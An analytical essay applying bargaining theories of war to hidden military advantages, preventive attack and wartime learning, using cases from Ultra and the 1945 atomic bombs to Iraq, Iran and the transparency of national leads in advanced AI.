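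Suppose that secret allies had no effect and that 3% of all pair-years saw a dispute. Of a thousand pair-years with a secret ally, 30 would then see one. If historians later discovered every secret alliance in the 30 dispute years but only half of those in the 970 quiet years, the known cases would show 30 disputes in 515 pair-years, or nearly 6%. Secret allies would appear to nearly double the risk of a dispute. The real bias is probably much smaller, because a treaty usually covers many years, and once historians find it they know about its quiet years as well. The bias may be larger for secret weapons, since a state can reveal one by using it in a war or scrap it unused without anyone learning of it.

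Studying only crises causes a different problem, because it leaves out the crises that never arose. Suppose a state with hidden strength faces 100 challenges and fights 10 wars. If its strength were visible, it might face only 20 challenges, but from more determined rivals, and fight 5 wars. A researcher who looked only at crises would find that one in four led to war when strength was visible and one in ten when it was hidden, so secrecy would look safer even though it doubled the number of wars. Bas and Schub largely avoid this mistake by including years without disputes as well as years with them, but studies of which disputes become wars are still open to it.

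Data sets provide little evidence about war between nuclear-armed great powers, because there has not been one. Bas and Schub's data end in 1923, and Early and Gartzke's cover the nuclear age but concern disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have not fought a war against each other. If the risk of war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for those 77 years would have been about 46%. If hidden advantages had doubled the risk to 2% a year, that chance would still have been about 21%. The absence of war therefore cannot show whether secrecy doubled the risk.

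## Secrecy, growing power and preventive attack

The best argument that secrecy can keep the peace is that a government cannot attack a build-up it does not know about. This applies to a state that is becoming stronger and would be in danger if its rival noticed. The Soviet Union developed its first atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had any. If American leaders could have followed the work month by month, some of them might have wanted to destroy the Soviet plants before they produced a weapon.

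The argument starts from Fearon's other main explanation for war, the commitment problem, which can lead two states to fight even if they have no secrets from each other.

### Why a visible rise in power can cause war

Suppose states A and B have to divide a prize worth 100 now and another worth 100 later. If they fought today, A would have a 70% chance of winning. The winner would take both prizes, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, so war is worth 140 − 10 = 130 to A and 60 − 10 = 50 to B. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the published models.

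If B's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 70%, B can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting over the second prize, so A can expect at most 40 of it. B can make up for this by giving A all of the first prize, which makes peace worth up to 140 to A, more than war. But if B's chance will rise to 90%, A can expect at most 20 of the second prize, so peace is worth at most 120 and A attacks now.

B would gladly promise A 40 of the second prize, because it would keep 60, more than the 50 it expects from war. But A has no reason to believe the promise, since B could get 80 by fighting once it is strong. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer such a guarantee to fighting, but both know it would become worthless.

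Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. It happens when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 200 − 130 − 50 = 20. A rise to 70% increases what B can secure by fighting from 50 to 60, a gain of 10, which is less than the surplus. A rise to 90% increases it to 80, a gain of 30, which is more.

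High war costs make preventive attack much less attractive. If war cost each side 60, as in the earlier nuclear example, it would be worth only 80 to A, and A could do better by taking the first prize. But a state trying to get nuclear weapons cannot yet impose those costs, so its rival has the most reason to attack before the programme succeeds.

Fearon uses Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 as an example. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without ever attacking Germany or Austria. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war. He does not think it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

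He also points out that a rising state may prefer to limit its own strength if doing so prevents an attack. In the example, B would do better to stop at 70% than to be seen heading for 90%.

### Hiding the build-up

Now suppose B's chance of winning will rise to 90%, but A believes it will stay at 30%. A asks for 70 of the first prize and expects to get 80 of the second, for a total of 150. These are the best terms A could get from a B with no build-up, because they leave B 50, exactly what it would expect from war.

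When the two states come to divide the second prize, A discovers that B has grown stronger and that A can get only 20. This brings A's total to 90, compared with the 130 it could have had from an early war. A now has only a 10% chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so it accepts the 20 and the two states never fight. If A had seen the build-up in time, it would have attacked.

Here secrecy clearly prevents a war, though it leaves A worse off. This result assumes that B's strength grows whether or not A can see it. That may be true of a country whose population and industry are expanding, but most military programmes are choices. If B knew that A would see a build-up and attack, B would do better not to begin one, because it would get only 50 from the war and would have wasted whatever it spent on the build-up.

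In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investments, not from economic growth outside a government's control, a distinction central to their theory. In their model, peace prevails when investments are perfectly visible to both sides, because the threat of preventive war deters states from making them.

This weakens the case for secrecy considerably. Railways, steel production and population are hard to hide. Weapons programmes are easier to hide, but a government can usually choose not to build them, so the build-ups that are easiest to hide tend to be the ones that openness could have prevented. The argument that secrecy kept the peace is stronger when a government would have gone ahead despite the threat of attack, or had already built so much that its rival would attack even if it stopped.

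### Attacking on suspicion

The danger is greater when A suspects a build-up it cannot see. If *q* is the chance that B is secretly rising to 90%, settling on ordinary terms is worth 150 − 60*q* to A on average. War is worth 130 to A whether or not the build-up exists, so A attacks if *q* is above one third. If A correctly puts the chance at 40%, it attacks even though there is a 60% chance that B is not building up.

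A cannot solve the problem by asking for more now. If B were building nothing, it would fight rather than accept less than 50 overall. If B were building, it would accept less, but it could not credibly offer A more than 120.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state that can invest undetected may be tempted to present its rival with the new weapons as a fait accompli, and that the rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence of a build-up. In the example, suppose the build-up reduces B's payoff by 30. If A never attacked, B would build, because it would end up with 110 − 30 = 80 instead of 50. If A always attacked, B would not build, and A would then have no reason to attack. The only stable pattern is for B to build one third of the time and for A to attack half the time, so two thirds of A's attacks are mistakes, made when B has not built.

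A stronger attacker may make more of these mistakes. If A could fight without losing anything, war would be worth 140 to it, and it would attack whenever it thought the chance of a build-up was above one sixth. B would build less often, so five out of six attacks would be mistaken.

In the example, an innocent B has no reason to admit inspectors, because A takes the whole gain from peace and B gets 50 either way. Even if B had more to gain, it would find innocence harder to prove than strength, because showing inspectors an empty factory doesn't prove that there is no other factory.

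### What a government learns while it waits

A government can wait before deciding whether to attack a rival's weapons programme, and many such programmes fail. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that can only partly observe a rival's nuclear programme. Unless the two sides reach a deal, the observer waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Much depends on when the programme happens to make progress and when the observer happens to find out. The observer may be surprised by a finished bomb or start a "mistaken" war over one that was not close.

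Better intelligence can make war more likely. Suppose state A puts the chance that a rival is building up its forces at 20%, too low to justify an attack. Its spies then look for a warning sign that appears in 80% of real build-ups and 20% of innocent programmes. Among 100 such rivals, 20 are building up and 80 are not, so the sign appears in 16 of each group. If A sees the sign, it raises its estimate to 50%, which is enough for it to attack.

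A therefore starts 32 wars, half of them mistaken, and still misses four build-ups. Without spies it would have started none. With perfect intelligence it would have started 20, or none if its rivals had expected to be caught and so had not begun a build-up. Having a little information can therefore be more dangerous than having none, even if full openness would be safe.

Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress and rivals' estimates of it explain how most past confrontations of this kind ended. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack may discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons but unintentionally encourage others.

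### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The Soviet bomb is the most important case because both sides were great powers, and it seems at first to support the argument for secrecy. The United States built intelligence systems to track the Soviet project (National Security Archive, 2005) but badly misjudged its pace. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to arrive in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

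In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic project, argued that if an unfriendly country began making atomic weapons, the United States should destroy its capacity to make them. The Soviet programme was a shallow secret, since American leaders knew that it existed but underestimated its speed. They expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, which gave them less reason to hurry.

The wrong date probably did not prevent a war. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. It had sent most of its army home, and planners expected Soviet troops to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. Many Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be immoral. In terms of the example, the expected losses from war were high, and nobody could be sure that bombing would decide the outcome.

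The American response to the Soviet bomb is better evidence than the estimates. By September 1949 the US government knew that the Soviets had tested a bomb. In 1950 the United States had roughly 300 bombs to a handful of Soviet ones, and its lead would shrink. The government considered preventive war and rejected it in NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950. One could argue that it was already too late for such a war, since even a few Soviet bombs might have reached European cities. Still, the United States did not attack after learning the truth, which suggests that it probably would not have attacked if it had learned earlier.

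Secrecy did little to protect China's nuclear programme from preventive attack. By 1964 American satellites had photographed the Chinese test site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly predicted a test about two weeks before it took place. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations discussed attacking the programme and approached Moscow about joint action, but decided against an attack.

### Iraq in 2003

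Iraq is the clearest example of an attack on a build-up that did not exist. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade unless it was stopped. The United States invaded in March 2003. The search afterwards found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and no sign that Iraq had restarted the nuclear programme it abandoned in 1991.

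Iraq's earlier secrecy had made the suspicion reasonable. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large Iraqi uranium enrichment program that Western intelligence had mostly missed. Secrecy had protected the program while it lasted, but because Iraq had hidden such a program before, a lack of evidence a decade later did little to reassure Washington.

Iraq let inspectors back in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. If the Bush administration was acting on a threshold like the one in the example, either the inspectors' report did not bring its estimate below that threshold, or the administration did not trust the inspectors.

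The threshold for attacking Iraq was probably low, since the Bush administration expected a quick and easy victory. But some officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein before they saw any new intelligence, and regime change had been official American policy since 1998. To the extent that this earlier goal drove the invasion, his secrecy mattered less. The case shows that a government can attack because of a mistaken suspicion, but it is poor evidence of how often great powers would attack each other for that reason, because Iraq could not retaliate as a great power could.

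### A hidden ability to slow a rival's rise

A declining state can also keep secrets. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, models a rising state that does not know how well its declining rival can slow it down with limited strikes or other hassling. He finds that the declining state may be worse off if the rising state learns that this ability has improved.

A simplified version of his argument uses the same figures. Suppose A can hold B's rise to 70% with a strike that lowers A's payoff by 5. A is then better off striking and settling, for 140 − 5 = 135, than fighting a war worth 130. The strike helps A if B is already building. But if B knows in advance that A has this option, B expects a strike instead of a war.

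In this example, a build-up costs B 5. If A would answer it with war, B would get only 45, so B does not build, and A gets 150 from ordinary terms. If B expects a strike instead, it can build, let A have the first prize, and still end up with 60 − 5 = 55. B therefore builds, and A gets 135, which is 15 less than it would get without the better weapon. If A can keep its ability secret, and B thinks that ability is less than 50% likely to exist, fear of war still keeps B from building.

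Schram calls this emboldening the rising state. He also describes a second problem: a state with well-known ways to strike becomes more predictable. A rising state that is unsure how much investment would provoke a war may stay well below that level. If it can work out that its rival will hassle it rather than go to war, it can invest more. He suggests that this helps explain the proxy wars of the Cold War.

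His main example is Operation Desert Fox, a four-day American bombing campaign in 1998 that followed Iraq's refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Schram argues that Saddam may have learned to expect air strikes, which he could survive, and so took risks that led to an invasion. This plausibly explains the four years when Iraq kept the inspectors out. But Saddam let them back in once American troops were gathering nearby, so he does not seem to have ignored the threat of war when it became visible. Schram also accepts that Saddam had another reason to refuse inspectors, who might record where his weapons were and help an attacker find them.

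Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor is harder to reconcile with the idea that a hidden capability restrains a rival. Schram notes that Syria knew Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but probably did not know about Israel's electronic-warfare capability. That secret capability helped the raid succeed, but it had not kept Syria from building the reactor.

### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists. The United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. These were preventive attacks on a partly visible programme. IAEA inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further.

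Inspectors could not tell whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran had not. Israel claimed to have evidence of secret work on a weapon and said that it could not wait. Iran had hidden enrichment plants before, including Natanz until 2002 and Fordow until 2009, so its denials had little credibility.

The case does not fit Debs and Monteiro's claim about transparency well. Iran's stockpile was the most visible part of its programme, but the threat of attack did not stop Iran from building it. However, their model assumes perfect transparency, and Iran may have expected to stay safe as long as it stopped short of a weapon. It may also have expected more attacks of the kind it had already survived, such as sabotage and the killing of its scientists. That would be close to Schram's argument, but there is too little evidence about the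 thinking of Iran's leaders to be sure.

Timing probably mattered as well. Israeli strikes in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, which Iran was likely to repair. Powell shows that a state that passes up the chance to strike first in effect shifts power to its rival, so a temporary opening can encourage an attack just as a rival's growth can. Israel also had hidden advantages of its own, including drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran before the attack. These advantages made the opening strikes more effective and may have made Israel more willing to launch them.

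The attack damaged Iran's nuclear programme but made it harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger war whose aims went well beyond the nuclear programme. Those other aims make it difficult to say how much the missing uranium contributed to the decision to attack. But bombing a state gives it more reason to hide what remains of its programme, and gives its enemies more reason to suspect that it is doing so.

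### When concealment protects and when it alarms

In these cases, hiding part of a programme looks more dangerous than hiding all of it, because a rival that sees some enriched uranium or a closed site has reason to suspect a build-up and cannot rule it out. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) find that when only one side has a new military technology, war is more likely if the other side's acquiring it would be likely to cause a large and lasting shift in power. A partly visible programme may make a rival fear such a shift even when the programme is small or failing.

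The secret also has to last until the build-up is complete. After that, in the example, A has nothing to gain from war, and B can safely reveal its new strength to deter later attacks. But if A discovers the build-up earlier, it has a reason and a chance to attack. Suppose there is a 40% chance that A discovers a secret build-up in time. Secrecy then lowers the risk of war from 100% to 40% if B would otherwise have built up openly, but raises it from zero to 40% if B would otherwise not have built up at all.

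Discovery may also change what A thinks B wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. Taking limited steps to contain the rising state can make that state's cooperation a more reliable sign of good intentions. With this option, preventive war is rational in the model only if the declining state knows that their goals are incompatible. But cooperation may be less convincing from a state that has just been caught arming in secret. Even so, secrecy does not prove hostility, because a peaceful state may hide its weapons to protect them.

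Openness has a similar drawback, since an attacker has to know where to strike, whether the target is a nuclear plant or an AI project. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of the sites were under IAEA safeguards, so inspection did not protect them.

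Hiding a site's location can make a limited strike impossible without removing the fear that led the rival to consider one. The rival then has to choose between accepting the build-up and fighting a larger war. It will usually accept a build-up by a great power that can retaliate, but it may decide to invade a weak state like Iraq.

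## Hidden advantages after fighting has begun

A strong state finds it harder to hide its strength once a war begins, because its enemy starts losing battles. According to the bargaining theory, many wars end because fighting reveals the private information that prevented a settlement beforehand, and the two sides settle once they mostly agree on each side's odds of winning. An advantage that stays hidden even while in use may slow this process, but it may also win the war before the process is complete.

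### How fighting reveals strength

Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner published an early version of the theory in 2002. In their model, a state that is unsure of its enemy's strength risks making a harsh offer, and if the enemy refuses, they fight a battle. The state learns something from the refusal and the battle's result, then makes another offer. Filson and Werner solved the model for wars of at most two battles. Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) allows longer wars and lets both sides make offers.

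In Slantchev's model, two states fight over a row of objectives, one battle at a time, and a state that takes them all wins the war outright. Only one of them knows the true chance of winning each battle. They stop fighting once they roughly agree on how likely the various outcomes are, which he calls the principle of convergence. For example, if both think that one state has a 60% chance of eventual victory, they can settle on terms that reflect those odds, even though neither is sure to win.

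The uninformed state learns about its opponent's strength from battles and negotiations. A weak state that pretends to be strong cannot keep winning battles as a strong state would. But strong armies also lose some battles, so the results are an imperfect guide to strength. Slantchev thinks negotiations usually reveal more, because a state that refuses a fair offer has to endure more fighting, and a weak state is less willing to do that.

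Slantchev (2006) later corrected a mistake in his proof, which he says leaves his main conclusions intact. In the correction's numerical example, a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its enemy is very strong. The state would win 15% of battles against a very strong enemy and 75% otherwise. Losing one battle raises its estimate to 27%, and losing a second raises it to 56%. But if the enemy refuses an offer that only a very strong enemy would refuse, the state immediately becomes certain that its enemy is very strong.

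How a secret affects the length of a war depends on whether it is about strength or the cost of fighting. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) model one side making offers in quick succession during a war. In their model, if only the enemy's costs are secret, the war ends almost immediately. An enemy that turns down a low offer can expect a better one moments later, so low offers don't work and the first side may as well make a generous offer from the start.

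If the enemy's strength is secret, the side making peace offers is also unsure how well it would do by fighting on. It may prefer to fight until it has good evidence that the enemy is strong. Fearon and Jin find that wars can then last for years, even if both sides can exchange offers at any time.

Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Long Wars*, prove a minimum for how long such a war is likely to last. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and A does not know which. Within a year of fighting, a weak B has a 39% chance of collapsing, a strong B has a 5% chance, and A has a 10% chance. Fighting destroys a fifth of what the disputed territory yields, and both sides discount the future at 5% a year. Their formula then gives a war against a strong B at least a 60% chance of lasting a year and at least a 31% chance of lasting two. A cannot safely give in much sooner, because a weak B would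 then pretend to be strong and hold out for the same terms.

### When the losing side cannot see why it is losing

A small advantage is much harder to detect than the one in Slantchev's example. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its enemy has a secret edge. The enemy would win 70% of their battles with the edge and 50% without it. The state loses seven of the first ten battles, as it should expect if the edge is real. But even if the two sides were equal, it would lose seven or more about one time in six. By Bayes' rule, losing exactly seven raises its estimate only to about 20%.

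If the state keeps losing at the same rate, its estimate rises as follows:

| Battles fought, 70% of them lost | Estimate if it began at 10% | Estimate if it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | 37% | 5% |
| 30 | 57% | 11% |
| 40 | 75% | 21% |

A state that has never imagined a hidden advantage of this kind gives it zero probability, and no evidence will raise that estimate. If a state starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the advantage exists, a single unmistakable demonstration could settle the matter. Seeing something that would happen 90% of the time if the advantage existed, and only once in a thousand times otherwise, would raise its estimate to 99%.

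The calculation assumes that the losing side considers only two explanations, that the sides are equal or that the enemy has an edge of exactly this size. Suppose instead that a general began by thinking any rate of defeat equally likely. After losing seven of the first ten battles, he would expect to lose about two thirds of future ones. He would have learned that his army was weaker without knowing why, and that may be enough for a settlement. So an unseen advantage probably delays peace most when the losing side has another explanation for its defeats, especially one it thinks it can fix, such as a traitor or a bad general.

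Some advantages stay hidden during the fighting until they decide the war. Fearon and Jin consider a case in which strong and weak enemies are equally likely to survive each period of fighting, but the strong one is more likely to win outright. The other side then learns nothing from a stalemate about which type it faces. A secret ability to sink missile submarines might work like this if its owner held it back for one decisive attack.

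Learning can also make a settlement less likely for a time. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, models a state that initially considers every probability of victory equally likely. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, the state demands 90 and the risk of war is 80%. If it first loses a skirmish, it learns that the enemy is probably strong and lowers its demand to 70, but the risk that the enemy will refuse even these terms is 84%. If it wins the skirmish, the risk is 67%. In this example, skirmishes reduce the average risk to about 76%, but half the time they raise it.

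Real wars also contain much less bargaining than Slantchev's model. Governments often fight for long periods over incompatible aims, seldom change those aims after a battle, and then start serious talks quite suddenly. Fearon and Jin suggest that each side fears looking weak if it concedes something, because the other could then raise its demands. Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, model two sides that can bargain at any moment and find that they too hold to extreme positions until much of the war is over. If governments learn little from each other's offers, they depend more on evidence from battle, so an advantage that obscures that evidence matters more than Slantchev's model implies.

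### Ultra

The best-documented hidden advantage of any great-power war is Ultra, the Allies' intelligence from German ciphers such as Enigma. To hide its source, the Allies had special units deliver it to a small number of commanders, who were not supposed to act on it unless the Germans could attribute the result to something else. In the Mediterranean, when the British knew a convoy's route from Ultra, they often flew an aircraft within sight of its crews before attacking.

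These precautions sometimes failed. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypted messages to hunt down the supply ships that Germany had sent to support the battleship *Bismarck* and other vessels. The Admiralty planned to leave two of them alone to avoid looking too well informed, but British warships came across them by chance. After losing nearly all the ships in a few weeks, the German navy investigated. It concluded that the enemy had not broken Enigma, and sought an explanation in chance, spies and the British ability to locate radio transmitters.

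German officers reached much the same conclusion after later inquiries. In the summer of 1943 a source in Switzerland warned them that the Allies were reading naval messages. By then they were blaming their submarine losses on Allied radar, and aircraft with new radar sets were in fact finding many submarines. The Germans also came to believe that their own radar-warning receivers were giving away the submarines' positions, and told crews to stop using them. Like the losing state in the example, they had several possible explanations for the same defeats, and most of those other than codebreaking were partly true.

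The German navy did take one effective countermeasure in February 1942, when it added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines. For about ten months, the British could read very little of the submarines' traffic. German submarines sank far more shipping in 1942 than in 1941, but only partly because of the new rotor. In the first half of the year, they found many American ships sailing without convoys. The Germans also had a hidden advantage, because until June 1943 they were reading a cipher that the Allies used to direct convoys. Still, the blackout shows how quickly the Allies could have lost Ultra if Germany had learned that they were reading Enigma.

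Historians disagree about how much Ultra shortened the war. Harry Hinsley, who worked at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British intelligence, thought it saved at least two years and probably four. He reasoned that without it the Allies would have taken longer to win in North Africa and the Atlantic, and would have had to delay the invasion of France. But his estimate assumes that events elsewhere would have been delayed too. The Soviet army was already doing most of the fighting against Germany on land, the Allies might have compensated with more escorts and aircraft, and the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. It seems fairly safe to say that Ultra shortened the war by some months, but an estimate of four years seems hard to defend.

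There is little evidence that Ultra prolonged the war by hiding from Germany how weak its position was. Many German commanders knew by 1944 that they were losing, and some of them joined a plot to kill Hitler that July. They could tell from the Allied armies, aircraft and factories, without knowing about Ultra.

The two sides' aims were the main obstacle to a settlement. In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender. They did not trust any promise from Hitler's government, they wanted to prevent Germany from starting another war, and they needed to reassure Stalin that they would not make a separate peace. Hitler refused to give up. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger finds that leaders who go to war expecting an easy victory usually learn they were wrong quickly and with fairly few casualties. He attributes the longest and most destructive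 wars largely to the commitment problem, and the Allied demand fits that account well. Even if Germany had known everything about Ultra, it would have had no offer to accept short of surrender.

### The atomic bombs of August 1945

The United States kept its advantage in atomic weapons secret for years, then revealed it by destroying Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. President Truman announced within a day what kind of weapon it was. Some Japanese army leaders doubted him, but a team that included the physicist Yoshio Nishina reached the city on 8 August and confirmed that the bomb was atomic.

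Japan's leaders could not tell how many atomic bombs the United States had. The navy's chief of staff argued that it could not have many. The army minister passed on a claim that it had a hundred, a figure invented under torture by a captured American pilot who knew nothing about the subject. In fact the United States used its second bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August and expected to have another ready about ten days later. Even a spectacular demonstration therefore left Japan's leaders uncertain about a large part of the American advantage.

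The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria early the next day. Japan's six chief decision-makers met on 9 August and split three to three over what terms to ask for, even after news of the Nagasaki bombing arrived. Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock that night, and on 15 August he announced the surrender.

Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack was a greater shock than the atomic bomb, because Japan had hoped Moscow would mediate a better peace. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the bomb. The emperor's statements don't settle the question. His public broadcast mentioned a new and cruel bomb but not the Soviet attack, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb. He may have given each audience the reason most likely to persuade it. Because the two shocks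 came within three days of each other, historians may never be able to separate their effects.

The convergence theory needs adjusting to fit this case, because Japan's leaders already knew that they could not win. They were betting against American resolve, hoping to make an invasion of the home islands so bloody that the United States would offer better terms. Spaniel (2018) argues in *Slow to Learn* that fighting may not make the two sides' beliefs converge when one is unsure whether the other is willing to pursue conquest. Japan could have lost several more battles without learning whether the Americans would accept the casualties of an invasion. The bomb weakened Japan's hope of better terms without answering that question, because it suggested that the Americans might not have to invade.

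The surrender terms also mattered here. Japan first offered to surrender on condition that Emperor Hirohito kept his powers. The American reply put him under the Allied commander's authority but did not abolish the throne, and it was vague enough for him to accept. If Washington had insisted on removing him, the same evidence about American strength might not have ended the war that week.

### Do governments learn from battles?

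If governments learn about their prospects from battles, wars should end sooner when battles have clearer results. Ramsay tested this in *Settling It on the Field*, using data on battles in twentieth-century wars to examine how power, casualties and battlefield information affected when the fighting stopped. Fey reports that Ramsay found little support for the idea that this information helped to end wars. Fey thinks we should expect this result if battles sometimes hasten a settlement and sometimes delay it, because the two effects may cancel out on average.

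Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, used more detailed data on when each country suffered its battle deaths in every war on a standard list of wars between states. He found strong evidence that states are more likely to settle as fighting accumulates, but only limited evidence that recent results have a separate effect. New leaders who took over after poor results were also more likely to end the war.

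This is roughly what one would expect from the ten-battle example, since an estimate changes very little after one defeat but a lot after forty. But fighting also uses up soldiers, money and patience. A government that settles after heavy losses may have learned that its enemy is strong, or may have known that all along and run out of the means to go on. The finding about new leaders does not show whether learning or exhaustion explains the settlement, because a new leader may read the evidence more honestly or may just have less reputation to lose by admitting defeat.

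Slantchev tested his theory in *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004), using data on roughly a hundred wars between 1816 and 1991. Evenly matched states tended to fight longer, and states that started wars tended to get worse terms the longer they fought. The worse terms make sense if initiators are often too optimistic and a short war means they judged the balance correctly. The longer wars between evenly matched states are weaker evidence, because such states may fight longer just because neither can defeat the other quickly.

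In *How Wars End* (2009), Dan Reiter examined what governments said and decided in six case studies, ranging from the American Civil War to Japan in 1944–45. Governments often failed to lower their demands after defeats. In May 1940, as France collapsed, the British cabinet considered asking about peace terms but decided to fight on, largely because it did not believe Hitler would keep any agreement. The Union raised its aims despite its defeats in 1862, adding the abolition of slavery in the rebel states to the restoration of the Union. Reiter also found cases in which battles changed demands. The United States, for example, decided to unify Korea after its victory at Inchon in September 1950 and gave up that aim after the Chinese counterattack.

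These studies test whether governments learn from fighting, but not whether secrecy slows that learning, because none of them measures hidden advantages. The Korean and Russo-Japanese wars are slightly more informative because both involved large hidden advantages. China's hidden army in Korea revealed itself within weeks, and by mid-1951 both sides had accepted that neither was likely to conquer the whole peninsula. They began talks that July but fought for another two years, mainly over whether to send prisoners home against their will.

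Japan's army also showed its quality early in the Russo-Japanese War, when it beat the Russians at the Yalu River in May 1904. Russia fought on for more than a year because it could still bring reinforcements along the Trans-Siberian Railway. By the summer of 1905 the main secret was a weakness, because Japan was short of officers and money and tried to hide it. In the peace treaty that September, Japan got much of what it had fought for but not the payment it had demanded. In both wars, battle exposed the original hidden advantage fairly quickly, and the fighting continued for other reasons.

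### When secrecy shortens a war

A state with a secret advantage can keep using it to win, or reveal it in the hope that the enemy will settle. Suppose the state would win in 20 months if it kept the secret. If it revealed the advantage, the enemy would either settle at once or find a countermeasure, in which case the war would last 36 months. Revealing the advantage then shortens the war on average only if the chance of an immediate settlement is above 44%.

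The Allies would have lost Ultra if they had told Germany about it. Keeping a clandestine capability like this secret is therefore likely to shorten the war, unless the enemy is close to giving up and would believe a disclosure.

If the enemy could do nothing about the capability, the war would still take 20 months even after a failed disclosure, so disclosure could only shorten it. Secrecy can prolong the war in this case, because the enemy goes on fighting at odds it would not accept if it knew them. A state would rarely have a good reason to hide such a capability for long, though it might do so out of habit or to save it for a later enemy. Even knowing the odds, the two sides would not settle if the stronger one wanted total victory or the weaker one expected it to break any agreement.

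Secrets can prolong a war more easily when the losing side holds them. That side has a reason to fight on until its new weapons are ready, and an enemy that doesn't know about them has no reason to improve its offer. In 1944 and 1945 Hitler counted on new weapons to turn the war around. One was a fast submarine that could stay underwater much longer than earlier types, and Admiral Dönitz urged Hitler to hold the Baltic coast so that crews could train there. Germany built more than a hundred of these submarines, but only two had started combat patrols when it surrendered, and neither had sunk a ship. The Allies knew a good deal about the programme from codebreaking, so German hopes for the submarine probably did more to prolong the war than Allied ignorance of it.

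## How far a lead in advanced AI can be hidden or proven

An unseen AI lead is an advantage in advanced AI whose existence or size the rival state does not know. Such a lead would be harder to hide than Ultra was, because companies build most of the leading AI models and want customers to know what the models can do. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, summarising an article in The National Interest, reports that private firms developed more than 90% of the most prominent models in 2025. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use some of the same models but publish far less about what they achieve with them.

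### What a rival can see

Released models are the easiest part of a lead to observe. Chinese developers often publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so a foreign government can test them on its own computers. Leading American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A Chinese analyst can question such a model but cannot inspect it, and its safeguards may block the requests that would reveal most about its military uses.

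Computing power is also fairly visible. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and analysts can estimate chip supplies from company accounts and trade figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. It also reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, so official sales alone would understate China's chip supply.

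A rival cannot see models that a laboratory has trained but not released, or the results of classified work. It gets only glimpses of how far armed forces have built AI into their planning and weapons. In July 2026 the US Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately, as Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports, citing the New York Times. A rival could infer from the dispute that some contractors use these products, but not how much the products improve a weapon.

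Chinese laboratories have become less open in some ways. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the Beijing company Z.ai took down its website's public list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Many Chinese laboratories also withhold details of their internal safety tests.

### Estimates of the gap

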